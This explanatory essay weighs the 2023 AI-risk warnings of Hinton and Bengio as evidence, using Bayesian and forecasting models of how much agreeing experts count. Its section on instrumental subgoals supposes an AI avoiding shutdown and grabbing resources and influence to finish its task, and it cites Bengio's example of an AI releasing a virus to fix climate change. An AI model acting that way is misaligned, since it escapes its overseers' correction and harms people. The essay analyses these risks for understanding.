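# The 2023 warnings of Hinton, Bengio and other AI pioneers as independent evidence of catastrophic risk

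## What the pioneers said in 2023 and which claims they made

In the spring and summer of 2023, several senior AI researchers warned publicly that the technology they had helped build might one day escape human control, or help people do harm on a scale up to human extinction. Others had given that warning for years, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had done about as much as anyone alive to make current AI work, and both said that until recently they had thought the danger was far off. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, called the fear ridiculous.

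That prize was the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. The Association for Computing Machinery gave it to the three men for their work on deep neural networks (ACM, 2019). A neural network is a program built from many simple units, which loosely resemble brain cells and influence one another through connections of varying strength, or "weights". A learning algorithm works through examples and adjusts the weights until pictures of cats yield the label "cat", without anyone writing down rules for recognising a cat. A deep network has many layers of these units, hence the name "deep learning". ChatGPT and its rivals are deep networks.

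Hinton, who was 75 in the spring of 2023, began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when most of his field thought they were a dead end. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what networks could learn through backpropagation, a procedure that traces an error back through the layers and corrects the weights. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in a well-known contest for recognising objects in photographs, and Google bought their company the next year. Bengio, a professor in Montreal who founded the Mila institute there, found a way to represent words as patterns of numbers, and his group did early work on attention, a mechanism central to today's language models. LeCun developed convolutional networks, the standard tool for images, and in 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

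Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had long-standing professional ties. LeCun did his postdoctoral work under Hinton. LeCun and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s and later ran a research programme that Hinton had founded. ACM said the three had "greatly influenced each other". In 2019 Bengio and LeCun also expressed similar views on how far the field had to go. Bengio told Communications of the ACM, in *Neural Net Worth*, that human-level AI might take a very long time, and LeCun told the magazine that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat.

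### The events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger successor GPT-4 in March 2023. The public statements came quickly after that.

- In March, Hinton told CBS that he had until quite recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less, as Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported. Could it wipe out humanity? "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," was his answer in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.
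- On 22 March came the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio heads its list of prominent signatories (Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March). Hinton did not sign.
- On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google. He had gone the week before, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, and he said that he wanted to speak freely about the risks, not to criticise the company.
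- On 3 May Bengio told O'Brien (2023), in *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more of an optimist by temperament.
- On 22 May Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, laid out his case step by step, with numbered hypotheses and claims.
- On 30 May Hinton and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced them as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. LeCun did not sign, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted.
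- In mid-June, at an event that Meta held in Paris, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", in the report of Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*.
- On 24 June Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, answered 22 objections, and on 12 August Bengio (2023), in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, described how he had come to change his mind.

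The statement of 30 May gives no date, mechanism or probability for extinction. Someone who thinks extinction quite unlikely and someone who expects it within the decade could both honestly sign it. To find out what Hinton and Bengio agreed on, one has to separate their worry into specific claims.

### Four claims

It comes apart into four claims. A small firm that is about to get a new manager can stand in for humanity.

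- The *timing claim* is that AI as capable as people may arrive within years or a few decades, not centuries. (The manager starts this spring, and not after everyone now on the payroll has retired.)
- The *capability claim* is that digital systems will go well beyond human intelligence once they reach it. (Before long the manager does every job in the building better than the person who holds it.)
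- The *control claim* is that people do not know how to keep such systems acting as intended. (The owners ask for fewer complaints from customers, and the manager disconnects the complaints line.)
- The *catastrophe claim* is that losing control of such systems, or their misuse, could kill or disempower most of humanity. (The manager has the passwords to the bank account, so one bad misunderstanding could sink the firm, and so could a crook who has the manager's ear.)

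The capability claim is probably the least obvious of these, because reaching the human level doesn't seem to guarantee that a machine will surpass it. Hinton's reason is that digital systems can be copied exactly, so many copies of one network can each learn from different material and then share what they have learned. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he compared this to 10,000 people who all know something whenever one of them learns it. Bengio wrote in August that people talking to each other pass on about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. So a machine that learned only as well as a person does from each example would still get through far more examples.

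The control claim relies on the idea of *instrumental subgoals*, which recurs in nearly every version of the worry. These are aims, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, that help with almost any final goal and so may arise without anyone having programmed them. People who want to open a bakery, finish a degree or sail round the world will all want money and good health as means to those ends. Similarly, suppose a capable system has the job of delivering parcels on time. If someone switches it off, parcels arrive late, so a system that plans well enough to predict this has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. More computing power and more influence over the roads would also help it deliver the parcels.

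Bengio made this argument in the June FAQ, in reply to the question of why machines should have instincts for survival and domination "like us", and he credited it to the AI safety literature. In May he had offered a cruder example, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that decimates the population, because humans are the main obstacle to the task and nobody had defined harm clearly enough. Such examples make only the narrow point that a system can do damage while doing what someone asked for. The claim that people do not know how to prevent this is a separate one, and Hinton was less definite about it than the headlines were. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he said that perhaps people will be able to keep smarter machines benevolent, "But maybe not."

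The catastrophe claim is about what "could" happen. Bengio concluded in May that a dangerous system could be built once people know the principles of superintelligence, and he granted that "could" does not mean "will". The claim also covers misuse, which requires no failure of control, because a system that obeys perfectly will also obey a murderer. Hinton's remarks to the *New York Times* on 1 May were largely about misuse by "bad actors" and how hard it is to stop them. Someone might therefore think the control problem is quite soluble and still accept the catastrophe claim.

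### Accepting some claims and not others

LeCun shows how far the claims can separate. In June he said that he expected machines to overtake human intelligence one day, though not for a long time yet, and that people who found a system to be unsafe would simply not build it, according to Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* (2023). Verdict reported his horizon as years or perhaps decades. That grants most of the capability claim and, on the loose definition above, the timing claim too. Hinton's "20 years or less" and LeCun's "perhaps decades" are not so very far apart. What LeCun rejected was the rest. He told Time's *Yann LeCun* that the fear was like imagining, in 1960, that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test flight and hope for the best. On this view people will learn control as they build,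 the way they did with aircraft, and no catastrophe follows. (His remark about not building unsafe things turned up ten days later as the fourteenth objection in Bengio's FAQ, in quotation marks and without a name. Bengio replied that people can be greedy, malicious or simply wrong about what is safe.)

The FAQ also contains a small piece of arithmetic that makes the same point with numbers. Bengio asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, all of them assuming no real change in regulation. Statement A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately set such a system a catastrophic goal. C is that, given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. D is that existing defences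 will protect people even so. The risk is then approximately

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D).$$

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming for simplicity that the two are independent once A is true. Suppose two readers both give A a 50% chance. One puts B and C at 50% each and D at 20%, and gets a risk of 30%. The other puts B and C at 10% each and D at 95%, and gets a risk of about 0.5%. They agree about when superhuman AI might come, but their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of roughly sixty. When two experts announce that human-level machines are near, they address only the first factor.

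Some of the objections to the warnings in May 2023 did not deny any of the four claims. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, disputed what deserved attention first. She complained to O'Brien that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and other harms already under way to worry about something farther off. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the "T" in ChatGPT and by then headed an AI company, came closer to a denial when he called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do.

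### One reason or two

People who cite the pioneers tend to treat agreement between two famous researchers as two separate reasons to believe them, while people who dismiss the pioneers tend to treat it as one reason repeated. There is a decent case for both views.

According to one of them, Hinton and Bengio made separate discoveries and were the people best placed to make them. They knew how the systems worked and had decades of experience with what they could not do, so their surprise meant more than a journalist's. In an interview quoted by Hamilton (2023) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, Hinton said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and that he took all winter and much of the spring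 to adjust to what he had found. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about losing control of advanced AI, before it came out in 2019 and had understood the argument, but he carried on with his research much as before. This suggests that new evidence changed his mind in 2023.

The other answer is that the two men were late to endorse an argument that had long been in circulation. The notes to the March letter list Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's book among a dozen works, most of them from before ChatGPT, and Bengio wrote in May of "over two decades of work in AI safety". That Bengio had read Russell also supports this answer, because it means he knew the argument before a shorter timeline made it urgent to him. Anyone who knew the book would learn rather little from hearing its reasoning repeated by someone more famous. They would learn that a very able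 reader had looked for a flaw and not found one, which is some evidence, but a good deal less than if he had discovered the argument independently. When Bengio's May essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed these risks for years, one commenter was pleased that he "understands the arguments" and thought the piece uniquely useful because it came from an AI person and not an AI safety person. The commenter valued the essay for who wrote it, and seems to have found most of its content familiar.

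Neither answer fully fits either man. In the August essay, Bengio attributed his new view of the timing to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own research on reasoning in neural networks. For the capability claim, he cited a talk Hinton had given in Cambridge in May, which he said explained it "nicely", but this doesn't establish whether he had already had the thought himself. He wrote that he concluded nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable after he "started reading more about AI safety".

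## How to weigh witnesses who may share a source

Philosophers and statisticians were working on the general question of whether agreement between two people gives one reason or two to believe a claim long before 2023. A small invented case is the easiest way to follow the question.

A town council owns an old footbridge. Of every 1,000 bridges of its age and type, 50 have a dangerous fault, so before any inspection the council should put the chance of a fault at 5%. Ruth, an engineer, inspects the bridge and reports a fault. Engineers with her record report a fault in 60% of faulty bridges and 20% of sound ones, so her report is three times as probable if her claim is true as if it is false. This number, the *likelihood ratio*, measures the report's weight as evidence. A report with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it should not change the council's estimate, however confident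 the engineer sounds.

If Ruth inspected all 1,000 bridges, she would report a fault in 30 of the 50 faulty ones and in 190 of the 950 sound ones. So 30 of her 220 alarms would be real, or about 14%. (There is a shortcut through odds. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by the ratio gives 3 to 19, which is 14% again.)

### A second signature

Colin, an engineer with the same record as Ruth, now also reports a fault. To know what his report is worth, the council needs to know how often he would back Ruth up when she is right, and how often when she is wrong. It could be any of these:

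- Colin inspects the bridge by himself, and Ruth's verdict makes no difference to his. He confirms 60% of her 30 real alarms, which is 18, and 20% of her 190 false ones, which is 38. The chance of a fault rises to 18 in 56, about 32%.
- Colin never goes near the bridge and signs whatever Ruth signs. He confirms all 30 real alarms and all 190 false ones, and the chance stays at 14%.
- Colin inspects the bridge, but he reads Ruth's notes beforehand and they influence him. Say he confirms 90% of her real alarms and 60% of her false ones. Then his report has a ratio of 1.5 given hers, and the chance is 27 in 141, about 19%.

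The council sees the same two signatures each time. What it needs to find out is how the second one got there.

When Colin works alone, his report and Ruth's have *conditional independence*, which means that once you know the truth of the matter, learning one report does not change how likely the other is. The definition holds the truth fixed because good witnesses tend to agree even if they have never met. Working alone, Colin would report a fault in 22% of all 1,000 bridges but in about 25% of those that Ruth has flagged, only because more of those really are faulty. That agreement is harmless, but it would be worrying if Colin tended to raise false alarms at the same sound bridges as Ruth.

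### Goldman's follower

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson choosing between rival experts should side with the larger camp. One of his cases is a guru with slavish followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions. Yet someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers, however many there are.

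Write $X$ for the guru's belief in a claim $H$, and $Y$ for the follower's. Then the likelihood ratio of the two together is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is what the follower adds. A blind follower of the guru is certain to agree whether $H$ is true or not, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1. Goldman noticed that it can also be 1 for a less devoted follower. If the follower agrees 80% of the time, or 40%, the fraction is still 1 as long as the figure is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". So occasional disagreement doesn't prove that someone is thinking independently. If Colin signs all of Ruth's reports except on days when he is away, his signature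 adds no evidence that a report is right.

The argument relies on three premises, and people have disputed two of them.

1. A listener should weigh reports by their likelihood ratios. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning (the standard theory of how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence), and one can make the objections below without giving it up.
2. The follower is as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. For clones that holds by stipulation. David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, whose replies come next, doubt that it describes the people we would normally call followers.
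3. A listener who knows nothing about how two experts reached their views may not simply assume that they are independent. The philosopher John Pollock put the opposite view to Goldman privately: absent evidence to the contrary, treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to the other's, and count heads. Goldman answered that two people in the same field very commonly owe something to the same third expert, even when neither has influenced the other.

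Goldman seems to have the stronger argument in his exchange with Pollock, but he conceded that a presumption of *partial* independence might be fair for scientists, because one can expect them to criticise each other. On that presumption, the second scientist would get some weight, but less than the first.

### Followers who check

Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), denied that the principle behind the guru case is true in general. He held that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples, which include people who pass on a rumour, are unconvincing. Lackey went further in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), arguing that it is hard even to say what sort of dependence would make an opinion worthless. Zach Barnett set out her argument at length in *Belief Dependence* (2019) before answering it.

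Lackey asked what the follower does. If Colin relies on Ruth but stays alert, he might check her figures, or at least ask around about her before trusting her. Either way, his agreement seems to add something. If he merely parrots her, he is being irrational, so he was never her equal as a judge of bridges, and we can discount him for that without any principle about dependence.

Suppose Colin goes through Ruth's figures, catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. He then confirms all 30 of her real alarms and only 95 of her false ones, so his agreement raises the chance of a fault from 14% to 24%. If he catches four mistakes in five, the chance rises to 44%, which is more than the 32% we would reach if he had inspected the bridge independently. A careful checker's agreement can therefore be stronger evidence than an independent witness's, even though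 he started from someone else's answer. Independence matters only insofar as it makes the second person more likely to object when the first is wrong.

Goldman could accept all of this. He described two ways for a second believer to add weight. The second believer can reach the belief without relying on the first, like a separate eyewitness, or can hear the first believer's reasons, think of objections the first had not considered, and find that they fail. So the two sides differ less about checkers than they appear to. They differ partly over whether to call a checker "dependent", and Barnett has some sympathy for the view that a follower who checks is at least partly independent.

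The case is harder if Colin only asks around about Ruth. He hasn't checked any of the figures, and once he decides to trust her, he is certain to agree with her. Lackey argues that his agreement is still evidence that Ruth has a good reputation. Barnett replied that this depends on what the council already knows. If it doesn't know how Colin's enquiries turned out, it can learn from his signature that he was satisfied, when he might not have been. If it already knows that he looked into Ruth's record and was satisfied, his signature adds nothing, because the council would have just as much reason to trust her if he had been off sick and never signed.

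Barnett observed that "equal" has two meanings in the parrot example. A parrot isn't as rational as Ruth, but he is exactly as accurate, so anyone who compares experts by their accuracy still needs a principle about dependence to explain why the parrot doesn't count. Barnett also described a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. People can judge a chicken's sex by its head movements or by its strut, and each method is right 90% of the time. One person uses the head movements and judges a passing chicken to be female, while millions of others use the strut and judge it to be male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female. The millions may have discovered their method separately and never have met, but anyone who had heard one of their judgments could have predicted the rest.

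Barnett himself defines dependence in terms of prediction. A second person's opinion depends completely on a first person's if, before hearing either, you could be certain that the second would reach their opinion given that the first had reached theirs. The two opinions are then worth as much as one. On this account, dependence is relative to what the listener knows, which seems a little odd at first but fits the case of the sick engineer. The premise "nobody ever misapplies" needs scrutiny, because real people do misapply methods. A second chicken-watcher would therefore add a little evidence by confirming that the first had observed the strut properly.

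Lackey also rejected a milder principle, that an opinion adds less the more it depends on another. She was right if the principle is meant to have no exceptions. The checker who catches four mistakes in five is one counterexample. Barnett gives another, in which two students have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area. When they agree, their answer is more likely to be right than one that two independent students of the same ability agree on. But sharing a teacher or a textbook tends to give people the same weaknesses, so the milder principle still works as a rule of thumb.

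Even philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else on this topic agree that the number of people who share a view means little unless their judgments are independent. Adam Elga, who thinks people should revise their views substantially when an equally good judge disagrees with them, called the requirement of independence "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, who thinks they often need not, wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence" (Barnett quotes them both). The central cases in Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) involve people who have exactly the same evidence and arguments, so any independence between them must lie in how they handled that material.

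### Four kinds of dependence

Two reports can depend on each other in several ways, and a likelihood ratio doesn't show which one applies. This matters because each kind of dependence leaves different mistakes undetected.

In the simplest case, two people have *the same evidence*. The council unscrews one bolt from the bridge and posts it to Ruth and then to Colin. Suppose that such a bolt is corroded in 60% of faulty bridges and 20% of sound ones, and that an engineer judges corrosion correctly nine times in ten. If Ruth says the bolt is corroded, the chance that the bridge is faulty rises from 5% to about 10%. If Colin agrees, it rises to 13%. If a hundred engineers agree, it is still just under 14%, because their agreement makes it more certain that this bolt is corroded, but examining it can't show whether the other bolts are like it.

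Sharing *the same argument* is slightly different. Ruth argues that bolts of this make lose half their strength in forty years, that the bridge is forty-five years old, and that half strength won't hold a crowd. Colin and a colleague each check this separately. They might well catch an arithmetic slip or a step that doesn't follow, and if neither finds one, the argument deserves more trust than before. But suppose the forty-year figure came from tests on a seaside pier, where salt air corrodes the metal. Checking the argument separately cannot show that the evidence behind it is typical, because that would require someone to test bolts from inland.

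When someone has been persuaded by another person's argument, Barnett suggests asking how likely they would have been to accept it if it were good, and how likely if it were bad. If the two likelihoods are nearly the same, perhaps because the speaker is very charismatic, the persuaded person's agreement adds almost no evidence. It also helps if the people who check an argument differ from one another. *Value of independence between experts* (2024) argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a hypothesis in error.

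With *deference to a person*, Colin signs because Ruth has thirty years of experience. He hasn't checked the arithmetic, the logic or the bolts. At most, he has checked that Ruth is reliable. This does no harm if everyone knows he is deferring, but it becomes a problem when a list of names reaches people who can't tell which signatories read the report.

The last kind is *encouragement to speak*, and it's the easiest to misjudge. Colin inspected the bridge months ago, found a fault and kept quiet until Ruth went public. He spoke because she did, but he had reached his judgement independently, so it can deserve full weight as evidence about the bridge. The council also has to consider everyone who stayed silent. Suppose that ten engineers had inspected the bridge separately, and that by now anyone who had found a fault would have said so. Two reports of a fault multiply the odds of one by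 9. But an engineer is twice as likely to find nothing on a sound bridge (80%) as on a faulty one (40%), so eight silent engineers halve the odds eight times, dividing them by 256. Together, the two reports and eight silences are strong evidence that the bridge is sound. If the other eight are afraid for their jobs, their silence means much less, and the probability of a fault is back near 32%. So the council needs to know how many people could have spoken and why the rest did not.

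One person can show several of these kinds on different questions. Barnett describes a student who copies his neighbour's answer whenever she has noted that she is 90% confident, and works the problem out himself whenever she is less sure. The question of whether he is independent of her has no useful answer, so we have to ask it about each of his opinions.

### How many judges a correlated group is worth

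Statisticians compress all this into a single number, for judges who estimate a quantity, such as how many tonnes the bridge can carry. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the *effective number of sources*. If there are $n$ judges, and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is $r$ (where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together), it is

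$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, has error variance $\sigma^2/n$. If each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. As $n$ grows, it approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

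| Correlation $r$ | 3 judges count as | 10 judges | 300 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 300 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.249 | 1.25 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three judges count as one and a half independent ones, and three hundred count as just under two. The number has a ceiling because each judge's error combines a part they all share with a private part, and averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the contribution of a further correlated expert as "usually very little".

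Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, lists the assumptions behind this version of the result. The errors follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve) and average zero, every judge is equally precise, and every pair of judges has the same correlation. Each of these assumptions can fail. If all the judges lean the same way, as they might if they all learned from a textbook that overstates the strength of steel, their errors don't average zero and the formula overstates the group's accuracy. If the judges fall into two schools, using one common correlation misses the most useful fact about them: one judge from the other school adds more than ten further judges from the same school. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report a similar finding by Robin Hogarth that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can improve the group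 more than adding the expert with the best individual record.

Real correlations can be high. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who all had the same five pieces of information, forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. For other groups of experts the figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. With $r$ at 0.6, thirteen managers count as about 1.6. One should be careful with that step, though, because the $r$ in the formula is a correlation between *errors*. Accurate forecasters produce similar forecasts just by being accurate, so a correlation between the forecasts themselves will make a group look more redundant than it is. (This is the point about conditional independence again.)

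Yes-or-no reports have a rough equivalent. When Colin had read Ruth's notes, their two reports multiplied the odds by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If $n$ independent engineers each had a ratio of 3, they would multiply the odds by $3^n$, and $3^{1.37}$ is about 4.5, so the pair counts as roughly 1.4 independent engineers. A ceiling of $1/r$ also appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), for experts who state probabilities. Correlation also makes unanimity much less reassuring. In simulations reported by *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all wrong about once in 66 questions if the correlation is 0.5, and once in twenty million if they are independent.

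Nobody can measure $r$ for a handful of people who speak once about something unprecedented. Even with plenty of data, $r$ is hard to use. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed two decades of research and reported that forecasters who weighted experts by estimated correlations did poorly, and that simple averages did well. Correlation still matters for how confident one should be in the average. If the judges are equally good and equally correlated, the simple average is the best guess whatever $r$ is, but its likely error depends heavily on $r$. So for a small group of witnesses, the formula is mostly useful for setting limits. Someone who thinks that half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source shouldn't count them as more than two independent witnesses, however many there are.

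### Screening off

One piece of information *screens off* another if you learn nothing more from the second once you have the first. If the council has Ruth's report and knows that Colin copies her, her report screens off his. Information that is screened off can still be good. In one of Barnett's cases, a student asks three reliable friends, who have worked separately, and adopts the most popular answer. If each friend is right five times in six, the student is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them. Her paper is therefore the best one to see if you can see only one, but you learn nothing from it if you have already seen her three friends' papers.

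One witness's report can make another's worthless without the reverse being true. Suppose Colin copies Ruth's verdicts but sometimes writes down the opposite by accident. Once a council has Ruth's report, Colin's adds nothing. But if the council received Colin's report first, it would still want Ruth's, because Colin may have copied her verdict wrongly. Barnett compares this to the way an original can help even when you already have a photocopy.

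An argument can also make the speaker's belief in it redundant as evidence, if the listener can judge the argument completely. A councillor who is an engineer and has repeated Ruth's calculation from the raw measurements learns little more from the fact that Ruth believes the result. Few listeners are in that position. A councillor who can follow the calculation but might miss a mistake still learns from Ruth's and Colin's belief in it that two competent people looked for a mistake and found none. Ruth may also know things about old bridges that she never wrote down. So her testimony carries less weight once the councillor has read her argument, and how much less depends on how well the councillor can judge it.

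### Own and adjusted estimates

Suppose Ruth and Colin now give probabilities instead of just reporting a fault. A person's *own estimate* is the probability they reach from the arguments and evidence alone, before allowing for what others think. Their *adjusted estimate* is the probability they state after moving towards others' opinions. Confusing the two can lead to serious errors.

Ruth and Colin have inspected the bridge separately, and each has found a fault. Each started at 5% and moved to 14% on the basis of their own inspection. Over lunch they compare notes. Each considers the other's inspection at least as good as their own, so both correctly move to 32%. In the afternoon the council phones them separately, and both say 32%. If the council assumes that each figure is based on one inspection alone, it will infer that each engineer found evidence strong enough to go from 5% to 32%,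 which takes a ratio of 9. It will then multiply 9 by 9 and arrive at odds of 81 to 19, or 81%. The council will have counted each inspection twice, when the evidence supports only 32%.

Averaging the two figures would give the council the right answer in this case, but averaging isn't safe in general, as a small example by Fernandes shows. Three forecasters start with forecasts of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. One of them talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other, and then each reports the average of the forecasts they know about, including their own. If the forecaster who talks to both started at 5, the reports are 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.33. If that forecaster started at 1, the reports average 2.67. The 

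forecaster everyone listened to gets extra weight, and a decision-maker who doesn't know who talked to whom can't correct for it. Fernandes proves more generally that the loss of precision is smallest when everyone hears from the same number of people and, among sparsely connected groups, largest when one central person talks to all the rest.

If you can ask only one person, an estimate they have adjusted for other people's views is normally better, since it draws on more evidence. When you are combining several people's views, their estimates before that adjustment are better, because you want each person to add evidence you haven't already counted. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others*, a forum post, compares this to reaching behind a box that displays a probability and taking out the evidence inside. People seldom say which kind of estimate they are giving, and some could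 not, because after years among colleagues with strong opinions it is hard to know what they would have thought alone.

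## Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton held one part of the worry at least eight years before he went public with it. In 2015 he was the keynote speaker at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London, where Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, also gave a talk. A reporter overheard the two talking as the meeting wound down, and *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, printed part of their conversation.

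Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

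The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. He said that was like asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her that way, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things had "not a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

So by 2015 he already doubted that people could control a smarter machine, which is most of the control claim, and he already expected governments to misuse AI, but he thought such a machine was too far off to be frightening. In a recent poll by Bostrom, AI researchers' median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, so Hinton expected it later than many of his colleagues did. In *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, Lambert (2023) asked him why 2070 had not been alarming enough. Hinton answered that people care much more about things that will happen in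 their children's lifetime. In December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he wished he had worried sooner.

LeCun complained in May 2023 that Hinton had only started thinking about these things a couple of months earlier. Hinton had in fact thought about the control problem before then and carried on working, so what changed in early 2023 was probably something other than his awareness of that problem.

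### How his dates moved

Hinton has given a date or range of dates often enough to form a rough series. The first entry below is a recollection that Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for the New Yorker, passed on in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio interview from late 2023. The two entries from March 2023 come from Hinton's CBS interview, which the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes at more length than the news reports did.

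| When | What Hinton expected |
|---|---|
| 1980s to 2000s (recalled in 2023) | perhaps 100 years to reach the AI of 2023 |
| 2015 | AI no sooner than 2070 |
| Until "quite recently" (recalled in March 2023) | general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less, with five years not completely ruled out |
| December 2024 | an even chance of AI smarter than people in 4 to 19 years |

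The entries aren't strictly comparable, since "general-purpose AI" and "AI smarter than people" are different things, but they show a more gradual change than the story of a sudden conversion suggests. Twenty to fifty years from 2023 is 2043 to 2073. So sometime between 2015 and the shock of early 2023, the year 2070 went from the earliest date he would consider to nearly the latest.

His dates have also moved little since. In the Nobel interview in December 2024, he said that his guess a year before had been 5 to 20 years, and that he supposed it was now 4 to 19. The far end of the range was still 2043, as it had been in March 2023. In a later CBS interview, Fortune reported, he said that progress had been faster than he expected and that human-level AI could arrive in ten years or less, though "could" leaves open how likely he thought that was.

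Hinton described a sudden change of mind about the capability claim in a lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. He said he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass the biological kind, but had suddenly changed his mind "a few months ago". Five days later he told Lambert that he had always thought AI would catch up with the brain, and was surprised only by the speed. These two statements don't fit together perfectly. Perhaps he expected machines to match the brain one day, but thought the brain would be very hard to surpass because it had a better way of learning. His reason for giving up that second belief draws more on his own work than the rest of his case does.

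### Two ways to build a learning machine

In his last years at Google, Hinton looked for ways to run neural networks on *analog* hardware. A digital computer stores each number as an exact pattern of components that are either on or off. An analog device represents a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and does arithmetic through the physical behavior of its components, which can use very little power. The brain is closer to an analog device, and it runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

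The abstract of the Cambridge lecture, on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page, sets out the comparison roughly as follows:

1. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture. In return, any two of them will do exactly the same computation if they have the same program, so the software is separable from the machine.
2. A network that learns could do without this. If nobody has to tell the hardware exactly what to do, each chip can be cheap and slightly odd, and the learning algorithm can find weights that exploit its particular oddities.
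3. Those weights are then useless on any other chip, because no other chip has the same oddities. When the hardware dies, so does what it has learned. Hinton calls this *mortal* computation.
4. To pass its knowledge on, an old analog machine has to show a young one its outputs and let the young one imitate them. This is more or less what a teacher does, and it is slow.
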